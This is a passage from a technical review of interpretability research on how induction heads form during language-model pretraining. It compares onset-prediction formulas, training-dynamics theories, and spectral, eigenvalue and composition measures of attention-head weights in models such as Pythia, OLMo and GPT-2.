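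Attention sinks complicate any study of weights late in training. In OLMo, the share of heads that are sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. A spectral change in most of that model's heads after 100 billion tokens would more likely reflect the formation of sinks than of induction heads.

### The heads that form are often not the heads that remain

The number of induction heads settles early, but Xu found that which heads qualify changes later in training. Among the heads that passed the test either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only 29% to 33% passed both times. With looser or stricter thresholds, this share ranged from 20% to 50%.

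The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had ratios of 165 and 156 when they formed, but these fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. One of Pythia 1B's final induction heads was not an induction head at first, and its ratio later reached 113. In OLMo, more heads became induction heads over time, and all of them remained so.

Heads that stop looking like induction heads can still contribute to induction. Three induction heads in Pythia became attention sinks. Disabling them when they formed lowered accuracy on repeated pairs by 10 percentage points, but disabling them at the end of training made no measurable difference. The two strongest induction heads in OLMoE became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token. Disabling one of these at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3 points, as did disabling another duplicate-token head that had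 never resembled an induction head. These end-of-training effects are uncertain because the final models got only 4% to 5% of the test items right with no heads disabled.

Yin and Steinhardt saw a related pattern in Pythia, where many function-vector heads start with high induction scores and lose them as their function-vector scores rise, but they never saw the reverse.

"The head that forms" can mean a head that acquires the behaviour first or one that has it at the end of training. Picking heads from the final checkpoint and tracing their weights backwards misses early heads that later changed roles, and may therefore date the mechanism too late. A study of weight spectra should score every head for induction at every checkpoint. Otherwise it could mistake a head's change from induction to another role for the formation of induction.

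### Predicting formation before training starts

Aoyama and colleagues showed that the onset of induction is predictable without looking at a model's weights or behaviour. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). They then fitted three straight segments to each model's curve of best prefix-matching scores and took the first bend as the onset. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 onsets, and fitted

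U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where U is the number of steps, B the batch size and C the context size. Multiplying by BC gives the number of tokens:

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38

Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. Model size made no significant difference. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

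Doubling the batch size makes the onset 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens, so the model with the earlier onset in steps can have the later onset in tokens. All the Pythia models have the same batch and context sizes, and the formula gives the same onset for each, near step 400, or just over 0.8 billion tokens. This is consistent with the clear induction scores seen by step 1,000.

The formula is less accurate for Olsson's small models. Their token counts imply batches of about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, for which the formula predicts an onset at 0.4 billion tokens, but the observed onset was at 1 to 3 billion. This may be because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens in those models, compared with only about 10 million in Aoyama's runs.

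The training data affect whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues measure two properties of the data. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

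They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, using word-pair statistics from real text. The fitted boundary, where the predicted best prefix-matching score is 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

For induction heads to form, the required reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads form with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although the text contains just as many repeated pairs. Repetition alone was not enough in synthetic data where each token was otherwise independent of the one before. No head developed a high prefix-matching score on that data, even with both values at 0.9.

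In natural text, changing the share of passages with repeated pairs had no significant effect on the onset, but more repetition made the scores rise faster afterwards. Formation therefore takes longer in data with little repetition, which would make it easier to see whether weights or behaviour change first.

These results also set a baseline for weight spectra, because a formula using only batch size and context size already predicts when induction heads form. A spectral signal that appears at the same step in every Pythia model adds no information about timing beyond that formula. A signal that tracks induction should shift when a change in batch or context size shifts the onset of induction. It should also be absent from models with the same architecture whose training data fall below the boundary, which are a closer control than a one-layer model.

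## What theories of training predict for the weights of an induction head

Batch size and context size predict when induction heads form, but not how their weights change. To study the weights, researchers derive the course of gradient descent mathematically in transformers simple enough to allow it. In most of these analyses, training strengthens a few directions or parameters at a time. The analyses reach different conclusions about whether this concentrates the spectrum of an induction head's QK matrix, and about which of the circuit's two heads develops first.

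### How gradient descent adds strong directions

An attention score depends on the product of query and key weights, which gives strong directions a disproportionate advantage. Take one direction in which a head's query and key weights both have a small strength u, and let g measure how fast the loss would fall if their product grew. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

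du/dt = g u, so u(t) = u(0) e^(gt)

Suppose two directions start at a strength of 0.001, one with g = 1 and the other with g = ½. The first reaches a strength of 1 at t = 6.9, when the second is at 0.03. The QK matrix contains the products of the query and key strengths, so the first direction is 1,000 times as strong as the second in that matrix, although its gradient is only twice as large. If the model trained a single merged QK matrix, both directions would grow at a steady rate and the ratio would stay near two. Many theories merge the matrices for convenience, but *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in linear attention where merged and separate matrices produced markedly different learning trajectories.

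*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin et al., 2023) proves that this growth can proceed one rank at a time. The proof covers gradient flow on the attention weights alone, with diagonal weight matrices and a very small initial scale α, and assumes that the weights settle at finite values. Under these conditions, training alternates between long plateaus, whose length grows as log(1/α), and short drops in the loss. In each stage, at most one head in the model gains one unit of rank, in either its QK or OV matrix.

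Language models meet few of these conditions, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary vision transformers and a GPT-2 model with Adam. They subtracted each head's initial QK and OV products from the later ones to isolate what training had added. The stable rank of the difference rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. Their curves average over all heads in a layer, so they don't show whether induction heads differ from the rest. *InRank* (2023) proves a related result for linear networks whose initial weights are not close to zero.

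At first, the difference from the step-0 checkpoint should rise in rank, starting from zero, while the full matrix should fall in rank. The full QK matrix of a Pythia-410M head starts with an effective rank of about 63, which falls once a few learned directions outgrow the random ones that initially hide them. Subtracting the step-0 checkpoint should therefore reveal learning earlier than the raw spectrum does, and it still requires no data.

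But a few strong directions can appear without induction. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) analysed a one-layer transformer, which cannot form induction heads. Its embedding and output weights first collapse to rank one while the query and key weights barely move. The query and key weights then grow along a single direction, which makes every token attend to the most frequent one. This preference later weakens, new directions appear and the cycle repeats. Experiments on the English text datasets WikiText and TinyStories showed the same stages. The rank of a QK matrix could therefore fall just because the head has learned which tokens are common.

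### A minimal model of the whole circuit

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, models both heads of the circuit. In its task, the model receives N pairs, each an item followed by its label, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of dimension D, so the model cannot memorise the answers. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped by a fixed matrix M. The first layer can learn M to find the item just before a label.

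The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. It merges the query and key weights, has no value matrices, and appends each layer's result to the residual stream instead of adding it. This gives 28D² parameters, but a symmetry argument shows that training explores only a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the value of D:

1. Rotating all items, all labels or all position vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.
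2. Such a rotation therefore cannot change the average gradient over all data.
3. The only D × D matrices that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity matrix I. Each block of the gradient is therefore a multiple of I or, for positions, a combination of I and M.
4. The weights start at zero, which fits this pattern, and every training step preserves it.

The three weight matrices have 3, 12 and 4 free coefficients, 19 in total. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model, only three became large:

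- α₃, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β₂, in the second layer, makes the repeated item attend to the label that retrieved a matching item.
- γ₃, in the output layer, outputs that label.

These three coefficients make up an induction circuit. A model that could change nothing else learned the task slightly faster than the full model.

A three-dimensional parameter space can still produce a weight matrix with more than three singular directions. β₂ multiplies a D × D identity block because the head must match every item equally well, and this block has D equal singular values. If β₂ is the only nonzero coefficient in the second layer, that layer's QK matrix has an effective rank of exactly D, however large β₂ becomes. The induction head can therefore form while its effective rank stays constant and only the size of the singular values changes.

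An ordinary head with 64 dimensions would behave similarly if it matched all tokens equally well. Its 64 singular values would be equal, so its effective rank would be 64, compared with 63 for a random head. Its stable rank would rise from about 35 to 64, but would fall if a few strong directions grew instead. Training on real text probably leads to something in between, since common tokens provide more training signal than rare ones.

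In the minimal model, two different mechanisms can also have the same spectrum. Another coefficient, β₁, multiplies an identity block that compares the repeated item with the original items rather than with what the labels retrieved. A large β₁ alone would produce a duplicate-token head with exactly the same singular values as an induction head with an equally large β₂.

### Which matrix moves first

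Muşat and colleagues next let only the three coefficients change. They assumed that all input vectors are perpendicular and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair, and proved that γ₃ then passes ½ first, followed by β₂ and then α₃.

Before any attention develops, each head averages over the context. This average contains a little of the correct label, so the output layer can start learning from it, but the signal shrinks as 1/N. γ₃ therefore takes time proportional to N to grow. The first layer's untrained average also gives each label a faint trace of its own item. β₂ can start growing from this trace, but the signal is of order 1/N², so its growth takes time proportional to N². Once γ₃ and β₂ have grown, the first layer receives a strong gradient and α₃ grows quickly. The induction head's matching weights thus grow before the previous-token head has properly formed.

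According to this bound, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the training time. In language models, by contrast, doubling the context size reduces the number of steps by 35%, according to the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted. A likely reason is that a language model learns from its prediction at every position, so a longer context gives more training signal per step, while the minimal task has one prediction per sequence.

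Two other proofs put the previous-token head first, but both train the layers separately. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones. It first trains a feed-forward layer, which learns which earlier tokens are informative, then the first attention layer, which learns to copy them, and finally the second, which matches the copies. The feed-forward layer converges exponentially fast, the first attention layer polynomially and the second only logarithmically. The paper argues that these different rates would produce the same order if all the layers trained together, and reports similar convergence in experiments that did so. However, the starting weights help, because each first-layer head already favours a different position.

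In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) also finish training a previous-token layer before they start training the second layer, so neither proof shows which of the two heads forms first in an ordinary training run.

There is more agreement that a head's output side develops before its QK matrix. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) found that in a one-layer transformer with small initial weights, the value weights align with a single direction while the query and key weights hardly move. The query and key weights lag because changing a tiny attention score barely affects the output until the other weights have grown. In a second stage, they start to change and collapse in rank.

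*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) finds the same order of learning in a model that is closer to an induction head and has inputs that already contain the previous token. The feed-forward weights learn first. The value matrix then approaches the identity while attention is still almost uniform. An induction head's OV matrix might therefore acquire positive eigenvalues, a sign of copying, before its QK matrix changes much.

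### Weight changes while the loss is flat

The second layer in the model by Wang and colleagues has two tasks: copying the token two places before the current one, and induction. Training has four phases. The layer learns most of the fixed copying rule, makes almost no progress on induction for a long time, learns induction abruptly, and finally converges. During the plateau, the strength w of the query and key weights grows exponentially:

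w(t) = w(0) exp(c t), with c proportional to w*² / ((1 + a)² L)

The plateau lasts for a time proportional to (1 + a)² L log(1/w(0)) / w*², where w* is the final strength, L is the sequence length, and a is the weight of the copying task relative to induction.

In their illustration, w starts at 0.01 and ends at 0.49. With steady exponential growth, it would reach 0.07 halfway through. The attention score depends on w², which would by then have grown 49-fold but reached only 2% of its final value. The weights would have grown sevenfold with hardly any effect on the loss. This growth could be hard to see in a real head, whose random initial weights aren't near zero.

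Experiments also show that models make progress during loss plateaus. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. Multiplying that attention by ten during training shortened the plateau, and reducing it lengthened the plateau. When they started from fully trained embeddings, query weights and key weights, the remaining layers learned without a significant plateau.

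For induction heads, the evidence comes from training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the examples that promoted induction were spread evenly across training, even though induction scores rose sharply. Influential examples from steps 1,000 to 1,100 also promoted induction if inserted into steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging. These results suggest steady accumulation, but they don't show that the singular values also change steadily.

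### Gradual and abrupt transitions

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, developed a theory in which no warning sign precedes the formation of a previous-token head. They studied one attention layer that must output the token before each position. Their Bayesian method finds the most probable attention pattern given P training sequences and a preference for small weights. Two numbers describe the pattern, one for how much the head attends to all positions equally and one for how much it attends to the previous position.

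The theory predicts different transitions for linear and softmax attention. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, the head first learns to attend to all positions equally. The previous-token pattern appears at around 300 sequences and sharpens gradually as the number of sequences, P, increases. In softmax attention, uniform attention and previous-token attention are two separate optima, and the best solution jumps from the first to the second at around 300 sequences. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Networks trained with Adam closely matched both predictions.

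Lavie and colleagues conclude that observable quantities give no advance signal of the jump in softmax attention. However, P is the amount of data, not the training step, and each point on their curves comes from separately trained networks. A network trained on slightly too little data shows no partial previous-token pattern, but a network that learns the pattern may still pass through intermediate weights during training. The theory also describes attention patterns, not spectra. In a wide enough model, it predicts the same attention whether the query and key matrices are merged or separate, even though the probable weight products differ. It is not known whether adding the second layer would make the transition more gradual.

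### Signatures to look for in checkpoints

| Predicted change | Theoretical basis | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The induction head's OV matrix changes before its QK matrix | Chen and Luo; *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* | Any head that learns what to output before where to attend |
| A few singular values of the QK matrix outgrow the rest | Boix-Adserà and colleagues; *Focus and Dilution* | Learning token frequencies |
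| Many singular values of the QK matrix grow together | Muşat and colleagues | A duplicate-token head |
| The QK matrix grows while the loss is flat | Wang and colleagues | Other mechanisms that have yet to affect the loss |
| The induction head's keys align with the previous-token head's output | Muşat and colleagues | Other circuits that use the same previous-token head |

Only the alignment between the two heads reflects how the circuit works.

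Averages can also hide changes in individual heads. Suppose a head has 64 singular values of 1 and training raises one of them to 5. Its stable rank drops from 64 to 3.5, but its effective rank falls only to 60.4. If the other 15 heads in the layer stay the same, the layer's average effective rank falls by 0.2. A study that averages over heads could therefore miss an induction head.

The predictions also depend on the optimiser. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, makes all singular directions of an update roughly equal in size, which removes the advantage of strong directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon in linear attention and finds that all heads learn at the same time. A sequence of separate rank increases might therefore appear in a model trained with Adam but not in one trained with Muon.

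*Unveiling Induction Heads* and Wang and colleagues give the previous-token head separate position weights, so the head can form without a QK matrix. Rotary models such as Pythia have no such weights, and Wang and colleagues warn that extending their analysis to rotary embeddings may not be straightforward. The plain QK product also misses part of a rotary head's positional preference, so the previous-token head's OV matrix may be a better place to look for the first half of the circuit.

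## Effective rank of query-key and output-value matrices across pretraining

In theory, as an induction head forms, its QK matrix can either concentrate on a few directions or strengthen many at once. In the most detailed record of real heads, from Pythia-1.4B, most QK matrices concentrate early in training and then partly spread out again, including those of heads that cannot become induction heads.

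### The early drop in Pythia-1.4B

*Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads* (Angerami, 2026), a blog post marked as work in progress, tracks the QK product of each of the model's 384 heads across the public checkpoints. It reports stable rank and spectral entropy, which this series of posts computes from squared singular values. It does not cover OV matrices.

In the four heads the post examines most closely, one singular value dominates almost as soon as training starts. Weaker directions then catch up and the spectrum flattens. Later it narrows again, to a different degree in each head. In the model's first layer (layer 0), stable rank and entropy both drop suddenly. Most of that layer's 16 heads reach their lowest values before step 20,000 (42 billion tokens), then rise slowly and level off. Angerami reports that most heads in the other layers follow the same course, although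 some behave quite differently.

Even within layer 0, the drop varies widely in depth and steepness, and at least one head never recovers. Other changes come much later, as in head 0 of layer 12, where the largest squared singular value peaks near step 30,000 (63 billion tokens), declines until it nearly equals the second largest, and then the two move apart. Either the two directions have swapped places or they have kept their order and changed content, and telling which would require the singular vectors. The trends in the head's stable rank and entropy also change at about the same time.

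The post has no random baseline for these curves. Each head in Pythia-1.4B works in 128 of 2,048 dimensions, the same ratio as in Pythia-410M, so a random QK matrix has a stable rank of about 70. Any drop should be measured from that value.

### Why a shared drop cannot identify induction heads

An induction head must read information from an earlier layer, so none can form in layer 0. Layer 0 is therefore a control within the same model, and a drop in effective rank there cannot be specific to induction.

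Something that affects most heads is a more likely cause. *Focus and Dilution* predicts that a one-layer transformer goes through a similar sequence as it learns which tokens are common. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found a comparable change in the activations of Pythia-1.4B: the number of dimensions occupied by the token vectors within a document falls sharply, recovers and then declines late in training. Any change in the vectors that all heads read could alter many QK matrices at once.

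Even if every future induction head shows the drop, it is a weak predictor when most other heads show it too. Observing the drop multiplies the odds that a head will become an induction head by 1/p, where p is the share of other heads that also show it. In Pythia-1B, Xu counts three induction heads among 128 at the end of training, and the same share of Pythia-1.4B would be nine heads out of 384. If 90% of the other 375 heads also show the drop, selecting every head with a drop would yield about 347 heads, of which 2.6% would be induction heads, compared with 2.3% if heads were selected at random. If p is 60%, the share rises only to 3.8%.

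The depth or timing of the drop might be more informative, since both vary between heads. Angerami grouped the heads by trajectory and found two broad types, but did not label any head by function, so the grouping doesn't show whether either type contains the induction heads.

Any comparison of a spectral measure with induction scores has to be made within layers. Olsson and colleagues found that most induction heads in their 24-layer and 40-layer models are in the first half of the network, and in Pythia-1.4B the QK weights of early layers grow sooner than those of later layers. A spectral measure could therefore correlate with induction scores across the whole model simply because both depend on the layer.

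### The spectrum's shape settles before the weights do

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, studied two GPT-2 and two LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They measured the separate projection matrices of whole layers, so their results do not cover single heads or QK and OV products. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives the same shares pₖ that determine effective rank, and measure how much the shares change in one step:

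variation(t) = √( Σₖ (pₖ(t + 1) − pₖ(t))² )

In GPT-2 Small, the variation peaked at around 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, as the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The variation then settled near 0.0001 when the loss began to decline more slowly, while the weights were still far from their final values.

Individual heads in Pythia-1.4B change for tens of thousands of steps. This seems at odds with the idea that the shares stop changing, because effective rank would then stop changing too and could not detect anything that forms later. The discrepancy may arise partly because a whole-layer measurement hides changes in single directions. Zhang and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure how close a spectrum is to its final shape; it equals 1 when two spectra have the same proportions. Suppose a whole-layer matrix in GPT-2 Small has 768 singular values of 1, and training raises one of them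 to 5. The stable rank falls from 768 to 32, but the cosine similarity between the old and new spectra is still 0.99.

A stable spectrum also doesn't mean that learning has finished. For a one-layer, single-head model whose weights keep growing, Zhang and colleagues prove that the variation eventually falls below a bound proportional to

learning rate / size of the weight matrix

As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes their proportions less. Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect because it makes each update smaller. In a GPT-2 Small run, the variation dropped immediately when the learning rate was cut tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300. A spectral change can therefore come from the training schedule alone.

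Models can even acquire new abilities almost entirely through changes in their singular vectors, which effective rank ignores. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) further trained pretrained OLMo 2 models on mathematics and other specialised data, then restored the old singular values of the attention and MLP matrices while keeping the new singular vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not suffer. Because these models had already been through pretraining, the result does not show that an induction head could form from random weights in the same way.

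### Warm-up can look like a transition

Most training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its maximum. The sum of the learning rates so far is a rough guide to how far the weights can have moved. For a linear warm-up of W steps, this sum after s steps, in units of one step at the full rate, is

s² / 2W during warm-up

s − W/2 soon after it

With W = 2,000, the sum is 250 at step 1,000 and 3,000 at step 4,000, so four times as many steps allow twelve times as much movement. A spectrum may therefore barely change at first and then change quickly, even if no mechanism has formed.

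This could explain much of a collapse that Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, observed in a modified transformer. They split a QK matrix into a symmetric part, which scores a pair of tokens the same in either direction, and a skew-symmetric part, which changes sign when the two tokens swap roles:

W_QK = ½(W_QK + W_QKᵀ) + ½(W_QK − W_QKᵀ)

The paper calls the second part routing. It defines a matrix's rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, so the results are not comparable with Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. It reports this rank by layer and does not measure OV matrices.

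The modified attention keeps the routing part and replaces the symmetric part with one damping number per token and head. In a 355-million-parameter version without layer normalisation, the routing rank of layer 0 fell from about 100 at step 1,000 to 4.58 at step 4,000. The 125-million-parameter models had a warm-up of 2,000 steps. If the larger model did too, its warm-up ended during this drop.

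The collapse was deepest in layer 0, while the last layer kept a rank of about 20, so it is not evidence of induction either. The final pattern did not appear with ordinary attention. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, routing rank was highest in layer 9 and lower in the last layer. Restoring layer normalisation to the modified design also produced a peak in the middle layers.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, describe a much slower warm-up. They list 32,000 warm-up steps for a small OPT model that they trained for 30,800 steps, so the learning rate was still rising at the end. For the query, key, value and output weights of whole layers, they counted the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of squares. This count fell steadily from about 590 to between 550 and 575 in every layer and for all four kinds of weights. The lack of a sudden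 drop fits the warm-up explanation, but the evidence is weak because the count would not reveal a few directions becoming dominant.

Angerami likewise suggests that the optimiser and schedule may produce some of the smooth features that heads share, and contrasts these with abrupt changes in the distribution of QK entries, which occur at different steps in different heads. The abrupt changes are better candidates for a signal because a shared schedule alone cannot easily explain their different timing. To test a candidate, researchers could repeat a run with a longer warm-up and score the heads for induction at every checkpoint. A signal of induction should change along with the induction scores, even if the longer warm-up delays both.

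### The changes measured in tokens

The table below lists each change next to the onset of induction that Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts from batch size and context size. They fitted the formula to ordinary transformers, mostly with short warm-ups, so the last two predictions are especially rough. The GPT-2 Small row assumes 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, a common choice for that model.

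| Spectral change | Weights measured | Billions of tokens | Predicted induction onset (billions) | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most heads in layer 0 reach minimum rank, Pythia-1.4B | QK products of single heads | before 42 | 0.8 | Attention sinks spread, function-vector heads appear |
| Low-rank outliers appear, OLMo 2 1B | Query and value factors of single heads | about 100 | 0.7 | Attention sinks may be spreading |
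| Spectrum shape settles, GPT-2 Small | Separate factors of whole layers | about 0.5 | 0.4 | Loss begins its slow decline |
| Routing rank collapses, modified 355M model | Skew part of QK products, by layer | 0.07–0.29 | 0.1 | Warm-up probably ends |
| Rank declines steadily, small OPT model | Separate factors of whole layers | 0–1.0 | 0.1 | Learning rate keeps rising |

The Pythia drop begins early enough to overlap with induction-head formation, but the post gives no exact starting step, and the minimum could be anywhere within a 42-billion-token range. Other changes, including the formation of attention sinks and function-vector heads, also happen in that time. In Pythia 1B, Xu found no attention sinks at 1.1 billion tokens, but they made up 11% of heads at 6.3 billion and 30% at 21 billion. Function-vector heads appear at about 34 billion. Sinks cannot easily explain the drop in layer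 0, since the first four layers of Pythia 1B never acquired any, but they could affect the timing in later layers.

Borodin and colleagues found that the effective rank of some query and value matrices in OLMo 2 was much lower than that of the rest from about 100 billion tokens onwards. Matrix norms also peaked around then. This is far too late to mark the start of induction, since a related model, OLMo 1B, had induction heads by 23 billion tokens. The shortest OLMo 2 run was already 20 billion tokens long. The known event closest in time is the spread of attention sinks in OLMo 1B between 117 and 264 billion tokens. Nobody labelled the heads, so it is unknown whether sinks caused the low-rank outliers. OLMo 2 also normalises its queries and keys, which could change when sinks form.

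The timing of the change near 100 billion tokens is uncertain because Borodin and colleagues compared separate models rather than checkpoints from a single run. They trained 1B models on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and added a published checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens. They drew the text for their own runs from a 100-billion-token sample, so the 400-billion-token run went through it about four times. The change could therefore reflect longer training, a different schedule or repeated text.

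The timing matches most closely in GPT-2 Small, where the spectrum settles within roughly 0.1 billion tokens of the predicted onset. But Zhang and colleagues did not score heads for induction, and the loss curve changes at the same time, so the match adds little to what the loss curve already shows.

### Output-value matrices and the missing test

None of these five studies tracked the OV product. Several theories predict that a head's output side develops first, which would make the OV product a more promising source of an early signal than the QK product.

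The closest evidence on OV matrices comes from *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024), which measured the effective rank of each layer's full attention output matrix in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The effective rank levelled off early in training in the larger models but kept falling in the smaller ones. Induction heads form at about the same step in all these sizes, so something else must explain the continued decline in the smaller models. The study used only two checkpoints between steps 512 and 10,000, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so it could have missed a brief change around the time induction heads formed. The full output matrix also mixes the outputs of every head in the layer.

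*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) calculated the effective rank of the query, key, value and output weights of all 144 heads in a fully trained GPT-2 small. The averages were close to the maximum of 64, but some heads were well below it, particularly in their output weights. The output weights may therefore be useful for finding differences between heads, although, unlike the OV product, they are affected by an arbitrary change of basis.

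A limited search found no study that tests the effective rank of individual heads' QK and OV matrices against their induction scores during training. The closest comparison concerns whole layers at a single checkpoint. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) examined a 24-layer model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the inputs to all of a layer's keys and values through one shared matrix. The effective rank of this matrix, measured as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares, averaged 59. It peaked in layers 7, 11 and 15, at 85, 79 and 88, whereas all five induction heads that the study detected were in layer 12.

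This is a weak negative result. The induction scores were only 0.19 to 0.25, and they were measured on children's stories instead of repeated random tokens. A matrix shared by eight heads also cannot show what any one of them learned, and a final checkpoint cannot show whether the rank changed while the heads were forming.

Researchers could test the link between rank and induction directly on Pythia. They would score every head for induction at each checkpoint, measure the rank of its QK and OV products with and without the step-0 weights subtracted, and compare heads within the same layer. They would also need to separate induction heads from function-vector heads, because a correlation between rank and induction scores could come from either group. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most models the top function-vector heads score around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. To show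 that rank changes before induction appears, researchers would need a new training run with more frequent checkpoints than the public ones.

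## Eigenvalues and head-to-head composition while induction heads form

Eigenvalues give some information about whether a head copies tokens or suppresses them, and multiplying the matrices of two heads shows whether the later head uses the earlier head's output. A head's rank cannot show either of these. In Pythia, both measurements change at the same time as the heads' behaviour. In one much smaller model, the connection between the heads began to strengthen well before induction appeared.

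### Sign and rotation

The sign of an eigenvalue λ helps separate copying from suppression. Eigenvalues can also be complex. These come in pairs a ± bi, and the matrix then rotates vectors within a plane. For example, a 90-degree rotation in two dimensions has eigenvalues i and −i, but its singular values are both 1, the same as those of the identity matrix.

A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so complex eigenvalues in a QK matrix show that the head scores some pairs of tokens differently when the query and key are swapped. They do not show which order it scores higher. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), which studies attention patterns, points out that a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so no measure based on singular values can distinguish a forward read from its reverse. Eigenvalues have the same limitation. For example, 90-degree rotations in opposite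 directions are transposes of each other, and both have eigenvalues i and −i.

### The copying test

Elhage and colleagues test for copying by expressing a head's OV matrix in terms of tokens:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

W_E converts tokens into vectors, and W_U converts the residual stream into scores for the next token. Each entry of M gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of another, and the diagonal gives each token's effect on its own score. The test statistic is

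copying ratio = Σₖ λₖ / Σₖ |λₖ|

It is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and close to 0 for random weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries. But it has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the head has dimensions, and these can be computed from a small matrix using the reordering shortcut described earlier.

In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 heads had clearly positive copying ratios, which matched what Elhage and colleagues found by inspecting the weights by hand. One-layer models cannot form induction heads, so the test is not specific to induction. A head's copying ratio could rise during training only because the head had learned to repeat tokens that often recur.

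The copying ratio describes copying on average, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which give the effect of attending to each token on that token's own score. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its copying ratio is 1, the maximum. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1. The ratio doesn't show this because attending to the second token raises its own score by 4, which outweighs the decrease.

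A ratio near zero is also ambiguous, because eigenvalues of 1 and −1 give a ratio of 0, and so do i and −i. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applied the same ratio to the QK matrices of a tiny model. One head had a ratio of −0.06, about what random weights would give. Its eigenvalues included a complex-conjugate pair at about 2.3 ± 1.6i, whose positive real parts nearly cancelled a negative eigenvalue.

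### A trace for the term that matches tokens

An induction head's own QK matrix may have no useful eigenvalues at all. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, one for the current token and one for the trace of the token before it. The previous-token head moves information from dimension 1 to dimension 2, and the induction head compares dimension 1 of the query with dimension 2 of the key:

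W_OV = [0 0; 1 0] and W_QK = [0 1; 0 0]

All the eigenvalues of W_QK and W_OV are zero. But the product W_QK W_OV is [1 0; 0 0], where the semicolon separates the rows, and it has an eigenvalue of 1 because a token now matches itself.

Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the ratio for this product, expressed in tokens. In their two-layer model, every induction head had an extremely high ratio for both the matching term and the OV matrix. They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because they composed strongly with an earlier head. Strong composition does not guarantee a high ratio, though. It only means that the product is large, and a large product can have negative eigenvalues or a balance of positive and negative ones.

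Olsson and colleagues turned the idea into a measure for tracking heads during training:

1. For every head in an earlier layer, measure its average attention to the previous token on a sample text.
2. For each of these heads, compute the matching term W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E, where W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one.
3. Add up the matching terms, giving each the weight from step 1.
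4. Take the trace of the result, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues.

A large positive trace means that tokens tend to match earlier copies of themselves. Unlike the copying ratio, the trace has no denominator, so it also grows if the weights get larger. The trace also depends on data, because step 1 runs the model on text.

In the small attention-only models, the trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score, and the copying ratio correlated well with the behavioural copying score. Olsson and colleagues calculated the trace for their small models throughout training, but used it to validate the behavioural scores, not to find out whether the trace or the scores rose first.

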